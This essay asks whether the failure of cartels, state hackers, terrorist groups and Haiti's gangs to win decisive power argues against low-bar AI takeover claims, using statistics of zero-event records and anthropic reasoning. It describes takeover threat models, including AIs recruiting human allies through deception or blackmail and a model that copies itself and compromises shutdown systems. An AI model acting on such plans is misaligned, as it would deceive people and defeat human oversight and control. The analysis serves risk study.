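# Why capable human adversaries have not exploited weak institutions to gain decisive power

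## The argument and the terms needed to judge it

Much of the writing about risks from advanced artificial intelligence concerns takeover, the possibility that AI systems gain control of the world against people's wishes. Part of this literature rests on the low-bar claim that human institutions leave so many points unguarded that an attacker with a merely adequate plan could win decisive power. Decisive power means enough power that no remaining coalition could stop or reverse the holder's control of the world.

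The world has always had people with skill, money and hostile intentions. Governments run hacking units, cartels field small armies, and terrorist networks recruit across borders, yet none of them has come close to running the world. Perhaps the defences are better than they look, or perhaps these groups failed, or never tried, for reasons that would not apply to a different kind of attacker.

### The low-bar claim

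In a well-known 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI systems could overpower humanity without superhuman intelligence. He asks readers to suppose that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, and considers only whether they would succeed. Earlier writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had imagined a machine far cleverer than any person, able to invent new weapons and out-plan everyone. Karnofsky assumes only that each AI can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do. Their advantage would come from their numbers, which he estimates at several hundred million copies soon after the first one exists, and from the money that so many skilled workers could earn.

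In the plan he sketches from there, the AIs recruit human allies through promises, deception or blackmail. The allies rent property and servers that no authority thinks to shut down. The AIs use these to make money, break into computer systems and build or seize weapons, until they can overpower everyone else. People already do most of these things on a smaller scale, so the record of human adversaries seems relevant.

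Yet Karnofsky calls civilisation "pretty robust", and notes that it came through world wars and huge social changes without seeming to come close to collapse. He fears an opponent that has only human abilities but can outnumber and out-resource humanity. A cartel with some tens of thousands of members is far too small to be such an opponent.

José Luis Ricón argues in his 2022 essay *Set Sail For Fail?* that a smaller advantage would be enough. He rules out advanced nanotechnology, superhuman persuasion and runaway self-improvement, then imagines a Google whose employees share thoughts directly, remember as much as they like and think a hundred times faster than normal people. He argues that, given enough time, this organisation would threaten mankind's existence. He also quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who argues that a small advantage can decide the whole outcome in competitive settings,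 as when a racehorse wins by a fraction of a second. Ricón is more cautious about prediction than many writers on the subject, and doubts that any intelligence could reliably start a civil war through some obscure chain of events.

Supporters of the low bar also appeal to history. Kokotajlo (2020) cites the conquistador Hernán Cortés, who was constantly outnumbered in Mexico but took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled a capital of more than 200,000 people through him. The 2026 essay *Precedents for the unprecedented* argues more generally that a smarter and better organised newcomer tends to rebuild its surroundings for its own ends, and that the earlier occupants cannot undo the result. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds a point about timing, describing an AI model that copies itself and compromises the systems designed to shut it down before anyone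 discovers its intentions.

The combined claim is that an attacker with ordinary human skills, enough members and little internal friction could exploit known weaknesses faster than governments could close them. Proponents differ most on how many members would be enough.

### What "weak institutions" means

Here, an institution is weak when its defences fall far short of what existing knowledge and money could provide. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gives a fair picture of this weakness in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. He writes that people today are slow and that large parts of government still run on pen and paper for no good security reason. He argues, optimistically, that a world with AI strong enough to threaten it would also have the means to build much better defences. The weakness reflects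 the present level of effort and might not last.

Ricón collects examples from computer security. In 2017, intruders entered the credit-reporting company Equifax through a flaw in a complaint form and reached the records of 147 million people. The company took more than two months to notice.

Equifax was a weak institution, but the intruders got data, not the power to make its staff follow their orders. An organisation can be easy to break into and still be hard to command, and nobody can remotely take over the paper-based office that frustrates Buterin. Break-ins therefore support only part of the low-bar claim. The rest needs evidence that outsiders can make institutions obey them.

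### The objection from human adversaries

Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. If human institutions were so weak that an adequate plan could win decisive power, some capable and hostile group would have won it by now, or at least come close.
2. State hacking units, cartels and terrorist networks have been capable and hostile for decades.
3. None has come close.
4. So human institutions are not that weak.

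Perhaps the nearest recent statement of this argument comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, although he discusses politicians and physicists rather than criminals or terrorists. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) argues that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. He also notes that physicists do not run the world. In his account, power comes mostly from "the authority and trust to get lots of people to collaborate with you". An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate, and scheming cannot substitute for that legitimacy.

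On this account, hackers and cartels failed because few people outside them would accept their orders, and a cleverer group would have met the same refusal. The argument is strong against a lone schemer but weaker against a large organisation. As a reader replying to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out, thousands of near-identical AI copies might combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's social sense, which humans can do only by getting different people to work together. Patel himself expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by normal commercial means, which would shift a great deal of power without any plot.

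The AI researcher Katja Grace arrives at a related objection by way of companies. Corporations pursue goals, seek power and do things far beyond any individual. Put the word "corporation" in place of "AI system" throughout the usual case for AI catastrophe, suggests Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, and the argument appears to predict that corporations will destroy the world. They have not. A defender can answer that corporations consist of people who rein them in, or that they lack the intelligence or the coherence. Grace's response is that the case for AI risk must then mention those features explicitly, so that it applies to AI and not to companies. The same demand fits cartels and terrorists. Anyone who explains their failure by some human limitation owes a reason to think AI systems would lack it. (Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable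 concern. She does not see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.)

People who think the bar is low are also puzzled. Ricón notes that a research team recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox, for about $100,000 and without exceptional skills, and he wonders why bioterrorists haven't done something similar. As of 2022, he knew of no terrorist group that had.

The objection depends mostly on step 1, which assumes that the groups wanted decisive power and were big enough to have a chance at it. Step 3 looks sound for the world as a whole but much less so for single countries.

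### Damage, control and destruction

"Control" and "power" are vague words in this debate, as Grace complains, and people on both sides slide between quite different outcomes.

Damage is the easiest to confuse with control. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the case to warn that similar groups with AI assistance could do far worse, which may well be true. But the attack gave the cult no hold over the Japanese state, and it is not clear that a deadlier one would have. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly insists that severe disruption is a weaker claim than a permanent loss of human influence, and that every step between the two needs its own argument.

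Controlling a country is also far short of controlling the world. Cortés held the emperor captive when, as Kokotajlo recounts, a Spanish governor landed with a force twice the size of his to arrest him for leading an illegal expedition. Cortés overcame that force, but a man whose own side can send an army after him does not hold decisive power. Hitler went from leading a small party to ruling Germany and much of Europe, and a coalition then destroyed his state. Both cases are evidence that a small group can capture a government, but neither man gained so much power that no coalition could reverse the result.

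The last confusion is between taking over humanity and destroying it. Karnofsky counts humanity as defeated if AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, which covers both. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, considered only extinction in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). His team concluded that some people would probably survive the launch of all the world's nuclear warheads, which number more than 12,000, and calculated that a pathogen lethal to 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To cause extinction, an AI would need four things: the aim itself, control of key physical systems, the ability to win human help and stay hidden, and the capacity to keep operating after society collapsed. The team judged extinction immensely difficult but not impossible. These findings are little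 evidence about takeover, which does not require killing everyone.

The philosopher Adam Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that an AI system could acquire a great deal of power without humanity losing its own, so the step from one to the other needs a defence. He distinguishes domination (illegitimate power over people), incapacitation (people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives) and disenfranchisement (humans lose their influence over where civilisation goes), and he treats extinction separately. A human dictator of the whole planet would hold decisive power but would not disenfranchise humanity in Bales's sense, because a human would still be deciding. "Decisive power" is therefore the more useful term for comparing cartels with AI systems, since it applies to both human and AI holders.

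### Three explanations for the record

The high-bar explanation is that no group has taken over because doing so is very hard, however large or well organised the group is. Nazi Germany, for example, had the army and industry of a great power and set out on conquest, but it still lost. A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, an essay against predictions of AI doom, suggests that the bar might be so high because a conqueror would have to be close to the best at research, engineering, running large organisations and communication all at once, and hardly any human is. This argument works better for individuals than for groups, which can recruit a specialist for each job.

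According to the scale explanation, no group has taken over because none has been both large and coordinated enough, but a group that was both might succeed. Google is large and has many skilled people, but Ricón describes it as losing much of its capacity to meetings, layers of management and staff turnover. A terrorist cell may lose less to these problems, but it has a tiny fraction of the people. If no group has ever combined great size with near-perfect coordination, there has been no direct test of what such a group could do, so past cases can't refute the scale explanation but also give it little direct support.

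According to the aims explanation, few groups have taken over because few tried. Most wanted money, influence, secrets or local rule. In 2021, for example, hackers who compromised an American oil pipeline had found a serious weakness in the country's energy supply, but they used it to collect a ransom, and the operator paid about $5 million to resume operations. More generally, Grace writes that trying to take over the universe would be a laughably poor way to achieve nearly all human goals.

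Her reason, though, is that taking over is extremely hard and requires enormous resources, so it rarely makes sense as a step towards anything else. The aims explanation therefore partly depends on the high-bar one. A cartel boss may leave the presidency alone because he only wants to sell cocaine, or because he thinks the army would defeat him. In the second case, his restraint is some evidence of a high bar. We can distinguish the two cases with evidence about what leaders wanted and believed, but not just by counting how few groups tried.

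Different explanations can also hold for different groups, and they have different consequences. If the bar is high for everyone, the low-bar claim is false. If scale was the obstacle, Karnofsky's version could still be true, since it always required enormous numbers. If hardly anyone tried, the record contains few real tests of the defences.

### Five questions to ask of every group

1. Did it try for control? An attempt, in the strict sense, is a sustained effort aimed at control of a country or the world. An attack meant to cause damage does not count, even a very deadly one.
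2. How large was it? Members, money and territory all matter, and so does the size of the state on the other side.
3. Could it coordinate? Ten thousand people who cannot trust or safely contact one another may achieve less than a few hundred who can.
4. Could it turn damage into control? After the break-in or the bombing, did anyone begin to obey the group who had not obeyed it before?
5. What stopped it? The answer might be police, a rival gang, an alliance of states, a quarrel among the leaders or a public that refused to go along. Some of these obstacles depend on the attackers being human, and others would face any attacker at all.

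## How much a record without takeovers can show

No group has won decisive power, but the strength of this evidence that takeover is hard depends on how many groups have tried. Several hundred serious attempts without a success would be strong evidence, while three would be weak. Doctors face the same difficulty when a new drug has harmed nobody so far, and the statistics they use give a rough measure of how much the takeover record can show.

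### The upper bound from zero successes

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no effect on the odds of another. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is high, a long run of failures would be surprising. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which the whole run would have had only a 5 per cent chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

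p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Success rates above the bound are hard to square with the record. Rates below it remain possible.

| Independent attempts, all failures | Upper bound on the success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 28 | 10% |
| 648 | 0.46% |

The last two rows use the sizes of two datasets on terrorist groups. Someone who counts only determined bids to rule the world might accept just three cases, and three failures cannot exclude even a success rate of one half. If they counted all 648 groups instead, they would conclude that takeover works less than once in 200 tries. The history and the formula are the same in both cases, so the estimate depends mostly on what counts as an attempt.

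For large n, the bound is very close to 3/n, an approximation doctors call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because none of their patients has been harmed.

The best estimate of a risk can be far below its upper bound, though. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound at 1.8 per cent, twelve times the known risk with the old agent. But doctors had reason to expect the new agent to resemble the old one. Taking that into account, Winkler and colleagues put the next patient's risk at 0.022 per cent. When nothing has happened yet, the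 estimate depends heavily on background knowledge. Even starting assumptions that statisticians regard as neutral can give upper limits from almost zero to 24 per cent after ten trials with no events.

A count of zero does not establish a rate of zero. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives. If false positives never happened, she certainly had the disorder. But with a false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000, the probability that she had it was only about 5 per cent, because the disorder was even rarer than false positives. Similarly, the absence of takeovers so far does not show that takeover is impossible.

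### A Bayesian example

The bound uses one success rate for all attackers, but the explanations for the record differ on whether large and small groups have the same chance of success. Bayesian reasoning can compare these explanations. It starts with a probability for each one (the prior), multiplies that by the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true, and rescales the results so they add up to 100 per cent.

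Suppose ten independent takeover attempts have all failed, and we consider three hypotheses with equal priors. The first is that the bar is low and any capable group succeeds 20 per cent of the time. The second, the high-bar explanation, is that takeover is hard for everyone and succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time. The third, the scale explanation, is that groups of the size tried so far also succeed 0.1 per cent of the time, but a much larger and better coordinated group might do far better. These percentages are only illustrative.

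| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of ten failures | Probability afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low bar for any capable group | 33% | 0.8^10 = 11% | 5% |
| Hard for everyone | 33% | 0.999^10 = 99% | 47% |
| Hard only at the scale tried so far | 33% | 0.999^10 = 99% | 47% |

Ten failures in a row remove most of the support for the low bar, but not all of it, since they would happen about one time in nine even if it were true. How much support remains also depends on the starting belief. Someone who began 90 per cent sure of the low bar, with the rest split evenly, would still give it a probability of about 49 per cent afterwards.

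The other two hypotheses make identical predictions about every attempt in the record, so more failures of the same kind can't change their probabilities relative to each other. After 648 failures, the probability of the first hypothesis would be close to zero, and the other two would be at about 50 per cent each.

The record lowers the estimated risk from the next cartel, but it provides very little information about an attacker of a new kind. Suppose that, if the scale explanation is true, a much larger and better coordinated attacker would succeed 20 per cent of the time. Before considering the record, the three hypotheses together give an attacker of the usual size a 6.7 per cent chance of success and the larger one a 13 per cent chance. Ten failures cut the first figure to 1.1 per cent but the second only to about 10.6 per cent. After 648 failures, the first falls to 0.1 per cent and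 the second is still 10 per cent.

Evidence on whether success rises with scale and coordination could break the tie between the scale and high-bar explanations. Nobody has taken over the world, but some groups got much further than others, and captures of single countries offer a partial test. The scale explanation becomes more likely if larger, more cohesive groups did better than small, quarrelsome ones, and the high-bar explanation becomes more likely if they did not. Evidence three times as probable under the scale explanation as under either rival would raise that explanation's probability from 47 to 73 per cent and reduce the high-bar explanation's to 24 per cent.

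Even a clear trend between group size and success might not continue beyond the sizes found in history. Larger groups also attract more opposition, so success could rise with size for a while and then fall.

### Which attempts to count

All of this takes the number of attempts as given. In practice it is probably the weakest part of the calculation.

Groups that never tried to take over should not be in the total, just as patients who never took a drug should not be in a study of its side effects. If only three of the 648 groups tried, the upper bound rises back from 0.46 per cent to 63 per cent. In the Bayesian example, if only three of the ten groups tried, the probability of the low bar is about 20 per cent instead of 5 per cent. The aims explanation therefore reduces the number of attempts without changing the chance that each one succeeds.

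Leaders who held back because they expected to lose may have been wrong about their chances. The groups that did try were not necessarily the most capable, since a well-run gang that already makes plenty of money has less reason than most to risk it on a war for the whole country.

A researcher compiling a list of terrorist groups may also leave out a movement that captured a state, or classify it as a revolution, because it became a government. This doesn't affect the count of world takeovers, which is zero on any list, but it could greatly affect the count of takeovers of single countries.

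Attempts are also rarely independent. Groups share sponsors, training camps and ideologies, and often fight the same government. If 28 groups were really four movements with seven branches each, and the branches of a movement always succeeded or failed together, the record would contain only four independent trials, and the upper bound would be 53 per cent instead of 10 per cent. The chance of success may also rise or fall over time, because attackers study why earlier attempts failed and governments repair the weaknesses those attempts exposed.

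### Changing technology and the vulnerable world hypothesis

The chance of success can also jump when a new technology arrives. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls the American admiral William Leahy, who was certain, wrongly, that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said that he spoke as an expert in explosives. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, but all his experience was with bombs that worked differently.

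Nick Bostrom (2019) generalises this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom argues that humanity has not drawn one because "we have just been lucky", not because of careful policy.

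Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no dependable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

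Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce, but nobody knew that before physicists worked it out. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them. The difficulty of getting the weapons held them back, and a new invention could remove that difficulty. If five semi-skilled people could, with a year's work, make a pathogen capable of killing billions, he expects civilisation would probably be gone within a few years.

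A black ball of this kind brings devastation rather than decisive power, so the hypothesis could be true even if the low-bar claim is false. Bostrom does mention conquest once, suggesting that European ships and weapons were something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas. Before 1519, no invader from overseas had defeated the Aztecs.

In *A toy model for technological existential risk* (2020), Robert Harling turns the urn into a forecast using Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that every possible share of black balls was equally likely at the start. After n harmless draws, the chance of at least one black ball in the next m draws is m/(n + m + 1). If each year since the beginning of farming counts as a draw, the risk of extinction over the next century is about 1 per cent. Counting only the past 250 years raises it to 28 per cent. If a draw is a year of one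 person's life, the risk is 62 per cent, and if it is a billion dollars of economic output, 90 per cent. Harling warns against taking the model too literally. The forecast depends mostly on how draws are counted, and the record can't settle that, just as it can't settle how to count takeover attempts.

If technology were making small groups steadily more dangerous, historical data might already show it. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2017), in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?*, believes technology is having this effect, because guns, explosives and malware all do more harm as they improve. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, replies that he has not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for any weapon, from poison to computer hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who argues that a person working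 alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that a Kalashnikov and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and that heavier weapons need large support teams.

Hanson has the better of this as far as the past goes. Schneier's examples show that weapons have improved, which is compatible with their also needing more people and money. But a flat trend is poor protection against a sudden jump, and Nielsen gives an imaginary example of one. On a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating, fire might be unknown for the whole of history. Then somebody learns enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark. The sand catches light, the burning magnesium pulls more oxygen out of the carbon dioxide, and the fire spreads across the planet.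 (He has made only basic checks of the chemistry.)

He uses a similar point against the argument that an easy catastrophe would have happened by now. That argument is reasonable if random events have already produced most of the possibilities. But matter can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of accidents have produced only a tiny fraction of them, and someone who understands the subject can go straight to the dangerous ones. Applied to takeover, this means past failures are weaker evidence if the winning plan needs knowledge that none of the groups had, though they remain good evidence about plans that many groups understood and had the means to carry out.

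### Luck and observer selection

Bostrom thinks humanity was just lucky. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that luck is hard to prove and that engineers do not invent at random, since they build each technology from neighbouring ones and can often see where a line of work leads. The ten attempts provide a stronger reply. If the danger had been high, they probably would not all have failed, so their failure is evidence that the danger was low. Luck is still possible, but it becomes a worse explanation with each genuine attempt that fails. If each attempt had a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance of ten failures in a row would be 11 per cent, and the chance of 28 in a row would be 0.2 per cent.

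A well-known objection to this kind of reasoning is that anyone who looks back will find a past without human extinction, however dangerous that past was, because extinction would have left nobody to look. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this observer selection effect makes estimates from historical frequencies systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that destroy all observers.

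That filter would not keep us from seeing most takeovers, because a group that won control of the world would normally leave people alive to rule, and those people would know about it. Since people could have found a takeover in their past and have not, its absence is ordinary evidence about how likely takeovers are. Harling suggests something similar about Bostrom's black balls, which by definition need not kill everyone.

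There are two exceptions. One is a takeover that killed all humans, which would count as an extinction for this purpose. The other is a takeover that led to what Sienicki and Sienicki call civilisational collapse, a large and lasting loss of the organisation, technology and institutions that keep global civilisation going. The survivors might have no archives and no time to do statistics, so a researcher who has a good library would be unlikely to find such an event in the past.

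Even in these cases, the objection may fail. Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that long survival is real evidence of low risk even when the danger is extinction. In the usual analogy, a woman fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only fish longer than six inches, so she learns nothing about smaller ones from her catch. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she could not have caught one. She should judge by the evidence she has, whether or not she could have had different evidence.

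Thomas then imagines Jack, who lives on Earth after many generations without a fatal volcanic eruption, and Jill, who watches from Mars. A fatal eruption would have prevented Jack's existence but not Jill's, so Jill can treat Earth's survival as evidence in the normal way. Jack and Jill know the same facts about Earth's history. They differ only in who they are, and Thomas sees no reason why that should bear on how often volcanoes erupt.

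Thomas also explains where he thinks the earlier argument went wrong. Suppose each generation has a 50 per cent chance of facing an eruption, and nine in ten eruptions are fatal. People at the end of a long line of survivors would typically find that only about one past generation in eleven had faced an eruption, so the true rate is 5.5 times the rate they observe. Thomas shows that survivors should not multiply the observed rate by 5.5, because a long line of survivors would be very improbable if eruptions were that common. The two effects cancel out, so the observed rate is a fair guide.

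Some of this depends on how to reason from one's own existence, which is disputed. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) describes the reference class problem, the difficulty of deciding which group of observers we should consider ourselves typical of. The forum post *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* argues that there is no anthropic shadow under either of the field's two main rules. The self-sampling assumption is to reason as if one were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. The self-indication assumption is to treat one's existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. The dispute matters much less for a takeover that leaves most people alive, since there would be plenty of observers either way.

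Thomas's argument is the best reply to the claim that the record reflects luck, but it applies to dangers that occur at a steady rate, such as eruptions. Four billion years without an eruption that ended all life are good evidence about next year's volcanoes. Decades of failed plots are likewise good evidence about the next plot by people with the same numbers and tools, but an attacker with much greater numbers or a new technology may face different odds.

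## Criminal organisations: influence over the state instead of its overthrow

Drug cartels are about as capable and hostile as any private group. They have money, weapons and long experience of killing officials. But they are an example of failed takeover only if they tried to take over the state, and it is far from clear that they did.

### Wars of constraint

Some analysts call Mexican cartels a "criminal insurgency" because they attack soldiers and weaken the state. The political scientist Benjamin Lessing (2015), in *Logics of Violence in Criminal War*, objects to this label because rebels and cartels have different aims. Rebels fight a state to take territory and resources from it. Cartels also fight wars of conquest, but against one another. When they attack the state, they fight what Lessing calls a war of constraint, which aims to change what the state does, for example to get fewer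 raids or a more favourable law.

Most theories of civil war treat decisive victory as important, but Lessing argues that it is impossible or undesirable in a war of constraint. It may be impossible because a cartel that can ambush a police patrol still can't defeat an army. It may be undesirable because prohibition keeps drug prices high, and because a cartel that governed openly would have to pay for schools and pensions and would be easier to find. Ruling a country did not protect Manuel Noriega, who was in power in Panama when American prosecutors charged him with drug trafficking. The United States invaded in 1989 and removed him.

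The "or" in "impossible or undesirable" matters a lot here, since only a cartel that could not win is evidence of a high bar.

*Logics of Violence in Cartel–State Conflict* (Lessing 2017) reports that almost every drug organisation faces some police repression, but systematic violence against the state is rare, even among cartels. Traffickers usually keep a low profile, and run or surrender peacefully when the police arrive. Lessing therefore has to explain why a few cartels find it worthwhile to keep attacking a state they can't or won't replace.

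### Violent corruption and violent lobbying

Some of the shooting is self-defence during raids. That does not account for threats, reprisals and terror, which Lessing explains by two mechanisms.

In violent corruption, a cartel threatens police officers and other enforcers while it negotiates bribes with them. Suppose that enforcing the law is worth e to an officer, in pay, promotion and self-respect. If the officer refuses a bribe, the cartel attacks with probability q and does harm h. The officer does better by taking any bribe larger than

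e − q × h

Suppose, for illustration, that e is $1,000. Without a threat, the bribe has to exceed $1,000. If refusing carries a one-in-twenty chance of harm that the officer would pay $10,000 to avoid, $500 is enough. If the chance is one in ten, almost any bribe is enough. Colombians called this choice between a bribe and violence *plata o plomo*, silver or lead.

Lessing finds that violent corruption is the more common mechanism overall and the main one in Mexico and Rio de Janeiro. It also helps explain why crackdowns have had such different results. According to Lessing's *The Logic of Violence in Drug Wars* (2013), state crackdowns over about six years drove a ninefold increase in violence between cartels and the state in Mexico, but a two-thirds decrease in Brazil. He attributes the difference to whether repression is conditional. A cartel loses little by shooting back if the police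 hit every cartel as hard as they can, but hiding becomes the better choice if the police save their full force for the groups that fight. From 2008, police in Rio announced many of their occupations of poor neighbourhoods in advance, which gave traffickers a chance to leave without a battle.

Criminal groups use violent lobbying to pressure political leaders into changing the law itself. Colombia is the main case. In the 1980s Pablo Escobar's Medellín Cartel used bombings, kidnappings and assassinations to stop the government from extraditing traffickers to the United States. The constitution of 1991 banned the extradition of Colombians, an unusually large concession for a criminal group to win. But Escobar had changed only one policy, and the state otherwise went on as before. Police killed him in 1993, and Colombia restored extradition in 1997.

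### Rivalry among cartels

Lobbying is rarer partly because its benefits go to everyone in the trade, which creates a collective action problem. In a hypothetical case, five cartels would each gain $100 million from a change in the law, and a terror campaign big enough to force the change would cost $150 million in men, money and police retaliation. The campaign is easily worth it for the group, which would gain $500 million, but a cartel that fights alone loses $50 million. If all five share the cost, each gains $70 million, but any one of them could gain the full $100 million by letting the other four do the bombing. Bribery avoids this problem because the protection goes to the cartel that paid for it.

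Turf wars make the problem worse, because a cartel that draws the army's attention may lose its routes to rivals who stayed quiet. Lessing therefore predicted that lobbying would be rarer where cartels fight each other, and his evidence supports this. Lobbying was more prominent in Colombia, where traffickers had already joined a mutual-protection organisation when the conflict began, than in Mexico or Rio. However, the comparison covers only three cases, and Colombian traffickers also shared an unusually clear grievance over extradition.

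A joint campaign to bring down a government would presumably be even harder to organise, because the cartels that did most of the fighting would end up weakest, and the partners would then have to agree on who would rule.

### Criminal governance in 18 countries

Cartels and gangs that leave the government in place may still set rules and keep order for people who live under it, which is called criminal governance. Researchers had described criminal governance in hundreds of places, but nobody knew how common it was until *Criminal Governance in Latin America* (Uribe, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) estimated its extent.

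Uribe and colleagues used the 2020 wave of Latinobarómetro, an opinion survey with 1,000 to 1,200 respondents in each of 18 countries. Interviewers asked whether there were gangs, armed groups or organised crime where the respondent lived. Those who said yes then heard a list of things such groups might do, including controlling robberies, imposing order, extorting people and using violence. Uribe and colleagues counted an answer as criminal governance if it included controlling robberies or imposing order. They did not count extortion alone, because a group that only demands money does little governing.

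Overall, 14 per cent of respondents reported criminal governance, with national figures ranging from 5 to 26 per cent. The overall share corresponds to 77 to 101 million people. When the researchers reweighted the samples to match census data more closely, the estimate fell to between 67 and 90 million. The lower figure is still about one in nine Latin Americans.

These people live with criminal governance, but not all of them are personally subject to a gang's rules. The question also didn't specify whether "where you live" meant the neighbourhood or the whole municipality, although the pattern of answers suggests that most people thought of their neighbourhood. Uribe and colleagues think the survey is more likely to have undercounted cases than overcounted them. Interviewers had trouble getting into gang-run areas of El Salvador, for instance, and a more detailed 2023 survey in Colombia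 found a rate of 15 per cent, against 9 per cent in Latinobarómetro.

People who reported criminal groups nearby had less confidence in the government and the police. Surprisingly, among those people, the ones whose local groups *governed* were more satisfied with the state than the rest. They considered local authorities more responsive and the police less corrupt. Criminal governance was also more common in districts with more police stations and military bases per head, and in those with more schools, hospitals and post offices. The correlations mostly hold up in a long series of checks, though those with the state's physical presence sometimes lose statistical significance when Colombia and Venezuela are left out.

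This correlation could arise because a busy local economy attracts both the state and a gang that wants to tax it, or because gangs that govern might help residents to organise and obtain public services. The researchers find it most plausible that the state's presence pushes gangs to govern. When officials in Medellín redrew administrative boundaries, some areas ended up closer to state institutions, and the gangs there began to govern more intensely. A gang that settles disputes and punishes thieves gives residents fewer reasons to call the police and some reason to shelter its members during a raid. Governments may also tolerate gang rule because they benefit from the order. The Primeiro Comando da Capital, a Brazilian prison gang, helped to turn São Paulo from the country's murder capital into one of its safest cities.

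Weak institutions explain where criminal groups are present better than they explain where those groups govern, so the idea that criminals thrive only where institutions are weak is at best half right. This supports the aims explanation in the specific sense that gangs do not seem to take as much power as local defences allow. If they did, they should govern most where the state is weakest. Their behaviour looks more like that of a business protecting its profits from the police.

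The same figures also partly support the low-bar claim. Tens of millions of people live where an armed private group keeps order, under states that function reasonably well, so making people obey cannot be very hard. But state forces can usually enter these areas when they choose, though sometimes only with violence, and the groups do not try to overthrow the state or break away from it. Residents obey them, but that is far less than control of the army or the treasury.

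### Haiti's gangs

Haiti, which was not among the 18 countries, is a much harder case for the aims explanation. Early in 2024 Viv Ansanm, a coalition of the strongest gangs in Port-au-Prince, besieged the capital and triggered Prime Minister Ariel Henry's resignation, as International Crisis Group's *Undoing Haiti's Deadly Gang Alliance* recounts. By June 2025 the gangs had "near-total control" of the city, and in March 2026 the UN human rights office said that one Haitian in four lived in a gang-controlled area, according to Africanews (2026).

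The gangs also overcame much of the rivalry that Lessing describes. ACLED, which tracks armed conflict, found that the gangs saw a planned foreign security mission as a threat and joined forces before it arrived. Their truce reduced fighting among them and freed them to make money and resist the police. The rivalries persisted, but a United Nations report describes gangs routinely pooling fighters, weapons and logistics against security forces. This cooperation suggests that a common enemy can solve the collective action problem, at least for a while.

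The gangs also became more politically ambitious. In January 2025 their coalition declared itself a political party, and GI-TOC's *Are Haitian gangs on the road to political recognition?* describes politicians' disagreement over whether to negotiate with it. The transitional government was due to end in February 2026, and the International Crisis Group warned that the gangs meant to use their influence to put allies in power. They also wanted an amnesty, according to Ground News' *New Report Details How Haitian Gangs Seek Political Power Through Populism*.

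Viv Ansanm's campaign was still partly a war of constraint, because a group that demands an amnesty expects the government to remain in place afterwards. Choosing the next government is much closer to control. It is hard to say whether Viv Ansanm made an attempt in the strict sense, but it came closer than any Mexican cartel has.

Haiti's gangs have not taken over the state. In April 2026, three weeks after a UN-backed Gang Suppression Force arrived, the prime minister told the Security Council that Haitian and foreign forces were slowly retaking parts of the capital. In July the UN Secretary-General called these gains "fragmented and fragile" (Le Nouvelliste, 2026), and in November the gangs still held large areas of Port-au-Prince, according to *Haiti Security and Crime Explained 2026* (Mendoza, 2026).

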